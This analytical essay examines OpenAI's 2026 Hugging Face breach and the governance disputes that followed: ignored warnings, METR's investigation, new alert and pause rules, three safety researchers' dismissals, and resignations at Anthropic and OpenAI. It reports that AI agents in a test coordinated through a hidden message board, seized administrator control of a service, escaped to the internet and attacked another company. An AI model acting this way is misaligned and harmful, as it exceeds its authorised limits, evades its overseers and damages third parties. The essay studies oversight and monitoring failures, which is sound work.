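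OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company "knew in late May". Some employees did, but if they told nobody who could act, that is not the same as the company knowing.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the message board and moving around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

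Just over a week later, the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service, and on 5 July another alert went off. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet.

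| Signal | Who received it | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' emails, months before the breach | Top executives | Executives put the release date first |
| Unusual agent behaviour, late May | An unnamed internal team | It did not reach the leaders who handled the 5 July alert |
| Alert, 27 June | On-call responders | They saw no need to stop the test |
| Alert, 5 July | Responders and the leaders in charge of incident response | They repaired the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |

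OpenAI explained the restart by saying that on 5 July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But the on-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen an agent using it in May. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board, which removed the most visible sign of the problem until agents set up a new board.

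The warning in the emails is the only one that was clearly heard and overruled. The observation in May looks like a warning that nobody passed on to a manager, but the public record is also consistent with a manager having heard it and done nothing. On 27 June, the people on call considered the evidence and misjudged it, and there is no sign that anyone above them took part in the decision.

The emails may have made the later silence more likely. Research on why employees keep quiet found that some had learned to do so by watching what happened to others. Staff who knew how executives had answered the two employees would have had less reason to report something odd in May. This is a guess, and nobody has published evidence that the May team knew about the emails.

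### OpenAI's account and its new rules

OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It attributed the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test tasks that may have been impossible and models trained to be very persistent. Its account of the months before the breach omits the two employees' emails, so the failure looks more unexpected than it was.

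OpenAI has come close to agreeing with those employees on the substance. Before the breach, it already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but concentrated on the models its staff used for coding rather than those in research tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In October, it said that a replay had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

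Better monitoring in the spring would probably have had a limited effect. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. Somebody also has to act on an alert, and the test continued after the one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

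Responders should stop a test when the expected harm from the flagged activity is greater than the loss from stopping. If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as that loss, they should stop whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1%. But the people on call see the loss from stopping at once, while most of the harm may fall on another company weeks later, so they are likely to wait until the chance of harm is much higher. A rule requiring them to pause unless they can rule out a real problem brings that threshold back down.

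A separate protocol will set out which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate, who responds, and who can approve a restart. These changes address the three signals in OpenAI's report fairly well. The duty to escalate covers what the team saw in May, the pause rule covers the signal on 27 June, and the restart rule covers the one on 7 July.

They would have done little for the two employees, who complained about weak monitoring before anyone had detected an incident. The protocol, as OpenAI describes it, doesn't limit an executive who hears such a complaint and chooses the release date. OpenAI also doesn't describe any duty to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee when an incident happens. It says only that its governance bodies, including the committee, have reviewed the investigation and the remedies.

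### The pauses in training

OpenAI blocked the cybersecurity test on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage, along with models derived from it. It also delayed training runs for its other frontier models. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company was holding back the release of Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices.

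In late September, about a month after announcing the new rules, OpenAI disclosed that its latest safeguards had failed to stop its newest model from reaching the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and began a full review. Days later, it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. By late October, the pause covered training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from House Democrats that Constantin describes.

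These pauses are better evidence of a change in priorities than the August promises, because they delayed OpenAI in a race with competitors. In the spring, executives had reportedly refused to slow testing because they wanted to keep a release date, but in September the company abandoned a release. It was under heavy outside pressure by then, so we can't tell how it would behave without that pressure. The second escape is evidence against the August reforms, but OpenAI disclosed it instead of leaving journalists to find it.

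### The limits of METR's investigation

OpenAI asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour independently. Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days in total and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

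Accounts of the investigation's scope differ slightly. METR says that OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but that nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. A summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the period OpenAI set as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude what the internal team saw in May.

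The limits on the subject matter of METR's review mattered more than the dates for establishing who knew what. OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were out of scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. METR's work is therefore strong evidence about the agents but not about the managers. The claim that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board protects them from a more serious charge, but no independent investigator has confirmed it.

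Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected in a letter to Altman on 2 September that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access". He also objected that the investigators had not seen all the models' output or anything from before 26 June (Casar, 2026).

METR's own description is more favourable. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted in the text. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits to use OpenAI's models in its experiments.

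METR admitted to a conflict of interest that affects any investigator who needs a company's invitation. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders next time, and this influenced some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks a full inquiry would need, including complete transcripts and interviews with staff. Interviews would be the quickest way to learn why the warning signals got no further.

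### What OpenAI told Congress

Casar had first written to Altman on 10 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring him to a conference presentation, a blog post and the technical reports. His September letter called this "insufficient" and listed what OpenAI had still not answered:

- how many times models had gained unauthorised internet access during training or testing
- how often in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone
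- what risk level OpenAI had assigned to the models under its Preparedness Framework, and when
- whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as some reports claimed

Casar wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied the disconnections. If they happened, they would support the two employees' complaint directly.

He also wrote that OpenAI let the evaluations continue after both alerts. That is fair for 27 June but slightly unfair for 5 July, when staff took the compromised service offline and made repairs before the tests resumed.

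On 29 October, a month after the emails became public, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again, pointing out that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings. None of the unanswered questions in Casar's September letter asked about warnings from staff, so the omission does not prove that OpenAI lied. The reply was still not fully candid, because anyone investigating poor monitoring would want to know that employees had complained about it beforehand.

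OpenAI volunteered embarrassing facts, including the May observation and the 27 June decision. But none of the signals it disclosed is known to have reached its top executives, while the one it left out had. The omission may have an innocent explanation, since the August report was about technical lessons and OpenAI said it was reviewing its response processes separately. The emails would fit naturally in that review.

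### Misjudgement or misplaced priorities

The handling of the alerts looks like a competence violation. Staff did not connect facts they had collectively known for weeks, and the on-call responders underestimated what the agents could do. OpenAI described the breach as the first known case of AI agents attacking as a group without authorisation, so responders had no earlier example to learn from. Sabin noted that Anthropic and Meta admitted soon afterwards that their models had hacked real systems during testing, which suggests that other companies had made similar misjudgements.

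The executives' answer to the emails is harder to excuse. They reportedly pressed on because of the schedule, not because they had checked the monitoring and found it good enough. A safety researcher who believes no release date justifies testing a powerful model without proper monitoring could reasonably see this as an integrity violation, even if nobody lied. The executives may instead have misjudged the risk, thinking it too small to justify a delay. The reported wording favours the first reading, but newspapers have published only a paraphrase of the reply.

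Documents that OpenAI should still have could settle much of this.

| Evidence | Would suggest a competence violation | Would suggest an integrity violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The executives' full reply to the emails | They had checked the monitoring and thought it adequate | They agreed it was inadequate and went ahead |
| The May team's messages | The team told nobody, or took the behaviour for a technical fault | A manager heard about it and kept it quiet to avoid a delay |
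| Records of the 27 June decision | Staff believed the agents could not get out | Someone told staff to protect the schedule |
| Drafts of the 31 August reply to Casar | Its writers did not know about the emails | They knew and left the emails out to mislead him |

On the present evidence, the breach of trust probably had two causes. The alerts failed through poor communication and poor judgement, and the emails show that executives made a choice some of their staff could not accept. Nobody has shown that OpenAI deliberately hid the warnings. According to The Next Web, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents. State investigators may therefore be able to read the full exchange even if OpenAI never publishes it.

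## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work depended on. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside groups OpenAI brought in to examine it.

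Directors and researchers had stopped trusting executives in the earlier disputes at OpenAI, but this time the company's leaders said they had stopped trusting the researchers. Leaders can dismiss people they distrust, and each safety researcher they dismiss leaves one fewer person who could tell the board something the executives haven't.

### Work that depended on outsiders

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies in which they described their work. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misalignment in AI models. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before helping to run OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand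 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition for pacing in July, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories.

Some of their outside work concerned monitorability, which is how well people or automated monitors can tell what a model is doing, and why, from the reasoning it writes out. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to jointly commit to preserving it. A company that gives up a more efficient design because it would be harder to monitor may fall behind rivals that adopt it, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. But companies can hardly agree to avoid a type of design without describing it at least in general terms, and model designs are among their most valuable secrets.

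Korbak's contact with METR raised a similar difficulty. When investigators point out gaps in the transcripts, as METR's did, their contact inside the company has to discuss what it holds, including material the investigators have not yet seen.

All three were also outspoken in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes posts they wrote in September. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%, and Wang warned about "speeding towards" AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

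### The search for a leak

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published an article about the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model. The design reportedly improved performance but left less of the model's reasoning visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

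In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of the three had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, with messages set to delete automatically. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs.

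Greenblatt was an outsider, but he had spent six days inside OpenAI that summer helping to investigate the breach. A message to him about agents' transcripts might therefore have been part of the investigation, while one about Astra's design might have been a serious leak. Nobody has published the dates or contents of the chats, so we can't tell which they were.

The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking than they seem. Someone leaking secrets would probably use them, but so might anyone who worries about a stolen phone. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to the directors in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Suppose an investigator thinks a researcher is 30% likely to have leaked, and that 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers use disappearing messages. Learning that the researcher uses them should raise the estimate only to 39%. These figures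 are invented, but the estimate can't rise much if the setting is common among innocent people. The deleted messages could also have been the best evidence for either side.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that they were not the source for The Information and did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs. That is plausible, though someone alarmed by such a design might also have wanted the public to know. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this leak. An investigation into one breach can properly uncover another, but people who know how this investigation began may assume that the three were behind the leak.

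Their letter doesn't mention phones, Signal or Greenblatt. The press reports describing these details appeared about two weeks later, so the letter is not a direct answer to them.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) found varying accounts of why OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers, but "nothing concrete". OpenAI made its fullest public statement in a post on 9 October, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

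| Audience | Reason OpenAI gave | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak, in person | The way he had communicated with METR | NPR |
| Balesni, in a call | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | NPR |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | NPR |
| Reporters, 1 October | Mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside evaluator | The Straits Times |
| The public, 9 October | Breaking clear policies; the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" | ABC News |
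| NPR | More than one violation, going beyond work with an outside evaluator | NPR |
| Fortune | A pattern of misconduct, with no link drawn to METR | Forlini |

The first three rows come from the researchers' own accounts. The explanations are consistent if each researcher broke several rules and was told about only one. But Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no other reason, no details and nothing in writing. If OpenAI had further evidence against him, he had no chance to answer it.

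OpenAI also didn't specify what kind of breach it was alleging. "Mishandling" could mean forgetting to remove a sensitive line from a document, a competence violation, or deliberately avoiding an approval process, an integrity violation. The company's references to broken trust and a pattern of misconduct suggest it meant something closer to the second. The public can't judge whether that charge is fair without knowing what the three researchers shared.

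In 2023, OpenAI's directors accused Altman of a lack of candour without saying what he had done. OpenAI, under Altman, was similarly vague when it accused three of its staff of mishandling information. It may have had good reasons to tell the public little, since describing the information could reveal it, and employers often avoid discussing former staff. Neither reason explains why it would withhold the details from the researchers themselves. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns, but predicted that it would not, because he thought the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext.

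### How the three researchers answered

Korbak argued that he had been doing his job. According to the letter, he "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood" at a time when staff were still working out how to run an unprecedented investigation. He had to communicate closely with the investigators to earn their trust.

This is a good answer to a charge that Korbak talked to METR too often, but a less complete answer to a charge that he told METR something he shouldn't have, because a duty to speak to someone does not entitle an employee to tell them everything. Korbak's messages to METR's staff and the agreement that governed METR's access would show whether he went beyond what OpenAI had allowed. METR declined NPR's request for comment on the dismissals.

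Balesni said he discussed his work on monitorability with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people supported it. He also checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Support for a project does not imply permission to share a particular document, and Balesni may have misjudged what was sensitive. A competitor might learn a lot from even a vague description, since two designs can differ in one important respect. But OpenAI's board is unusually well placed to assess this defence because, if Balesni is right, some of its members knew about the work at first hand and can remember whether they encouraged it, without relying on an executive's summary.

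Wang had permission to use an executive's inbox for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

OpenAI should be able to check nearly all of this from its own records. If her first request to IT predates the email, and she reported opening it as quickly as she said, this incident was at most a minor competence violation, for which the IT department was mostly responsible. Her candour in reporting it would also count in her favour. If the logs showed she had opened several sensitive messages over a longer period, her account would be much harder to believe. OpenAI's claim of repeated violations could refer to something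 like that or to something else.

The three also mentioned rumours inside OpenAI that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They said the claim rested on a mistaken assumption and that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

### Clear policies or rules still being written

According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". They added that if people could be dismissed in October for conduct that was normal in September, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

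Both sides could be right, because a company can have a clear general rule and no settled way to apply it. Suppose OpenAI's policy barred employees from sharing confidential information outside the company without approval. An employee who sent a model's design to a friend would plainly break it. The policy would be less clear for an employee whom OpenAI had assigned to help outsiders investigate an incident. The assignment might count as approval, but even then the employee would need to know whether it covered only transcripts from the days under investigation or also the model's design, which may explain the agents' behavior.

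OpenAI could show that the rules were clear by publishing the relevant policy with the date of each change. It would also have to show that it had told the three researchers about the changes, since an employee who follows the July version of a rule in September may simply have missed an update.

One of OpenAI's replies slightly weakens its position. The researchers recommended that the company set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, which OpenAI shared with NPR, that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. It is hard to see why this recommendation was needed if the existing policies were already clear. The leader may have meant only that OpenAI should explain its policies better, but staff can't reliably follow a policy that nobody has explained to them.

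OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Whichever account is correct, OpenAI had more than two years' notice that safety staff might exchange drafts with outsiders and disagree with the company about what was confidential.

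An unclear rule can discourage even the contact it permits. Suppose a researcher counts a useful conversation with an evaluator as a gain of 1 and being fired as a loss of 500. They will avoid the conversation if they think the chance of being fired for it is above 0.2%. The public might value the same conversation far more, but the researcher bears the risk. A clear rule can bring that chance close to zero for permitted conversations while keeping it high for forbidden ones. Threatening harsher punishment without clarifying the rule would deter both kinds of conversation.

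Requiring written approval for every disclosure would remove most of the doubt, but it would slow an investigation and let executives influence what investigators hear. If Korbak had needed permission from the managers of the security response to mention a missing record, METR's work would have been less independent of them. It would be better to give him a written list of subjects he could discuss freely and to name someone outside those managers' teams to decide doubtful cases quickly. That person could also report refusals to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so its members would know what the investigators had not seen.

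### OpenAI's need for secrecy

OpenAI had strong reasons to protect its information that autumn. The dismissals came weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI staff had long warned leaders that outsiders could steal the company's technology. Astra had reached OpenAI's highest risk level for cyber capability, and details of how to build such a model could help a less careful developer make another.

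Information about a security incident can be dangerous because an investigator's notes may describe unfixed weaknesses or name victims who don't yet know about an attack. NPR reported that OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activities and notifying organisations whose systems they had affected. Even a trustworthy outsider with this information could put those organisations at risk by losing a phone.

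OpenAI could also reasonably object to work messages that delete themselves. They prevent the company from finding out what an employee disclosed and make incidents harder to investigate. Several states have told OpenAI to preserve documents, although the chats with Greenblatt may predate those requests. A rule against disappearing messages for work would be easy to state and to follow. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it had one.

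Protecting sensitive material doesn't require keeping it from every outsider, since an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can examine it without publishing it. OpenAI had accepted this when it gave METR and Redwood access, and Altman had promised on 12 September to expand such access. The company therefore wanted both more outside scrutiny and tighter control of information. These aims conflict unless the company tells staff exactly who may receive what.

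The secrecy of model designs is the hardest case. If the report about Astra was right, the design OpenAI wanted to keep as a commercial secret was also a safety problem, because it made the model harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called monitorability "fragile" and said it was getting worse. The researchers agreed with him, so the open disagreement was largely about who could discuss the problem with people outside the company. If only executives may do so, outside experts will hear about a worrying design only when executives choose to tell them.

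### Whether staff became more afraid to speak

The most serious consequence the researchers claimed was that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders. The message to staff, Wang wrote, was that they "could be next, without being told why".

The direct evidence for this is thin. It comes from three people who had just lost their jobs at the company. They may well have heard from frightened colleagues, but they did not quote any or say how many there were. No survey compares staff before and after the dismissals. Forlini described continuing controversy among employees, which suggests they had not gone silent about the decision.

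Even so, some chilling effect is likely, since Milliken and colleagues found that people can learn to keep quiet by watching what happens to others. If a researcher sees OpenAI dismiss METR's main contact and doesn't know why, the safest response is to talk to METR less, even if OpenAI had a good reason that it hasn't disclosed.

The phone inspections could add to this. An employee's phone may hold messages to a lawyer or journalist, or private messages from colleagues worried about a launch. A security team looking for one leak could see who else had raised concerns in confidence. It is unknown whether OpenAI's staff saw any such messages, or how freely the three agreed to unlock their phones. But a colleague who heard about the inspections might not put a concern in writing, leaving the board with less evidence if the concern proved right.

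OpenAI tried to reassure its staff in the memo, which it said it had circulated on 7 October, the day before the three went public. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the research leader wrote, which suggests that leaders thought some employees needed to hear this. The statement probably helped those who already trusted the company, but employees who suspected that the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext had little reason to believe it.

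Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it did not dismiss the three for their opinions. Hundreds of its employees had signed the pacing petition, so the company would have had many other people to punish. Korbak's post in September also shows that he felt free to criticise it then. But an employer can retaliate by enforcing a rule selectively. Judging whether OpenAI did so requires knowing how it treated employees who handled information in the same way but had not criticised it. If it had kept several who used disappearing messages with outside researchers, the case for retaliation would be much stronger.

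The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in evaluators, and in November it reached agreements with four organisations, including METR. The METR agreement is good evidence against the worst version of their fear. It doesn't show that employees speak to METR's staff as openly as before, which matters because embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

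The board could measure this better than outsiders can. It could ask evaluators whether staff had become slower to answer questions, and commission an anonymous survey whose raw responses OpenAI's managers could not see. The researchers had addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. If the committee accepted management's account of the dismissals without speaking to the researchers, it would be relying on one side of the dispute.

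### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals and OpenAI's security incidents. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and objected that OpenAI had dismissed them for sharing information with an outside safety group, as Constantin reported. They asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss people for sharing safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

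Calling the three researchers "whistleblowers" means assuming part of what is in dispute. A whistleblower normally reports wrongdoing or danger. Korbak described routine contact with investigators whom OpenAI had invited, and Wang described an accident with an inbox. Balesni's work on monitorability comes closer to whistleblowing, but he said his managers knew about it. No one has shown that any of the three was one of the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the breach.

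The letter contained 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. The lawmakers wanted to know what information the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for speaking to safety groups or oversight bodies. These are the right questions for establishing whether the three broke a rule, but they are less useful for exposing selective enforcement, because the lawmakers did not ask about people who had done the same and kept their jobs.

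The signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel OpenAI to answer. Congressman Greg Casar had already complained about OpenAI's reply to his August letter, calling its "unwillingness" to provide information "deeply concerning". His office published the same complaint to Anthropic.

It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by the deadline, or whether an independent reviewer has since examined the dismissals. Such a reviewer could read the confidential material without publishing it, and report whether the policies were clear when the three researchers acted and whether OpenAI had applied them consistently. The researchers would presumably welcome a review, since they have asked for the specific allegations against them. OpenAI could use one to defend its decision without revealing the information it says they mishandled.

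## Two public resignations in autumn 2026: Jacob Coxon at Anthropic and David Robinson at OpenAI

Two employees of AI companies resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. On 3 October, two days after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left the company.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain to someone who could change things, which he called voice. A public resignation combines the two, but someone who resigns can no longer raise concerns inside the company or see what it does next.

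### What Coxon alleged

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text before developers refine its behaviour. He was not on a safety team. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and, by his own count, four months at Anthropic.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts in which Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, which is a charge of carelessness and therefore a competence violation. People at Anthropic did understand, he wrote, but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He could not accept that principle, so his complaint about Anthropic describes an integrity violation,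 although he accused nobody there of lying to him.

His description of OpenAI doesn't fit everyone there. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Willison (2026) quoted this the day before the resignation.

Coxon objected mainly to the companies' strategy. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead people to cut corners. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Coxon had not called either company's safety work fake.

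Coxon did accuse many executives and senior researchers of playing down their worries in public. He wrote that they chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and expressed fear in private. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hadn't hidden the danger altogether, since they had all said publicly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Anthropic's replies

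Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, posted in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) thought these endorsements set the case apart from earlier resignations.

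The replies are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. They are weaker evidence that those beliefs are right, because Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. They are also little evidence of how freely Anthropic's staff can speak, because the company's leaders had long warned about extinction and Hubinger probably risked little by agreeing. It would be a harder test of that freedom if an employee said publicly, just before a launch, that a particular safety evaluation was inadequate.

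Anthropic's official statement to CBS was more guarded and referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). On 12 September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

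They still differed on the remedy. Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not said what people should do. This is a little unfair, since Coxon had also suggested agreements between American companies and urged researchers to call for different conditions.

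paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh, because Amodei's essay also committed Anthropic to letting in embedded evaluators. Within hours Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*. But we can't credit Coxon with either promise. Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind, including the attack on Hugging Face, and he may well have started a 3,900-word essay before Coxon resigned.

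None of the repairs tested in the experiments quite fits this dispute. Coxon and Anthropic's leaders largely agreed about the facts, so there was little for an apology or a denial to address. More candour would not have won him back either, because he objected to a plan that Anthropic's staff had explained to him openly.

### What Robinson alleged, and OpenAI's reply

Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to 凤凰网, he was responsible for the safety team's transparency work, led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He was therefore criticising a system he had helped to build.

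Robinson wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He regarded the Hugging Face attack as typical of the industry. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's error from becoming a disaster. He told Simon that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

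Robinson's view that rules can't fix the problem carries weight because he wrote some of them, but better rules might achieve more than he suggests. The framework he drafted lets OpenAI's leadership approve a launch without consulting the Safety Advisory Group. Requiring a second person outside the chief executive's control to approve each launch would provide some of the backup he wants, though whether staff told that person what they knew would depend on the company's culture.

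News reports of Robinson's essay don't mention any claim that executives lied to him. He alleged a lack of care, a competence violation, which is the kind people in the experiments forgave most easily. However, the experiments tested a single mistake, and Robinson described repeated failures. After each failure, people have less reason to believe a promise to improve.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that spokesman Drew Pusateri also said the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. The pause and the decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra support OpenAI's case, because both show that it doesn't always put its launch schedule first. But the claim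 about capability is hard to accept less than three months after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company.

| | Coxon | Robinson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Pretraining research | Safety reports and the Preparedness Framework |
| Main complaint | A strategy of racing rivals to superintelligence | A culture too hurried to be careful |
| Alleged dishonesty | Executives sound calmer in public than in private | None reported |
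| Proposed remedy | Agreements to slow down, perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities | Backup systems like those at nuclear plants and airports |
| Company's reply | Agreed about the danger, differed on the remedy | Said it keeps strengthening its practices and had paused some training |

Some readers doubted the motives of people who leave on principle. 凤凰网 quotes one who wanted them all to disclose how much equity they held and how much they had sold. Coxon disclosed that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and that he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity makes his sincerity easier to believe, much as penance did in the cooperation games, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about the risk.

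### Two leavers and two cultures

These cases don't support the conclusion that Anthropic's staff understand the danger and OpenAI's are careless. Coxon is one of the few people who have worked at both companies, but he spent far longer at OpenAI and did not work on safety at either. Robinson compared OpenAI with nuclear plants and airports, not with Anthropic.

The number of public resignations is also a poor measure. Suppose 200 researchers at one company think its culture is unsafe and 1% of them resign publicly, while 50 at another think so and 4% do. Both companies have two public resignations, but the first has four times as many worried researchers. Counts of reported errors in Edmondson's hospitals were misleading in the same way.

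People also leave for different reasons. Tech Brew (2026) reported that in February 2026 the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, saying he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. That may be right, but it is an outside commentator's opinion. To compare the companies properly, someone independent would have to ask current and former employees of both the same questions.

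### What each departure did to oversight

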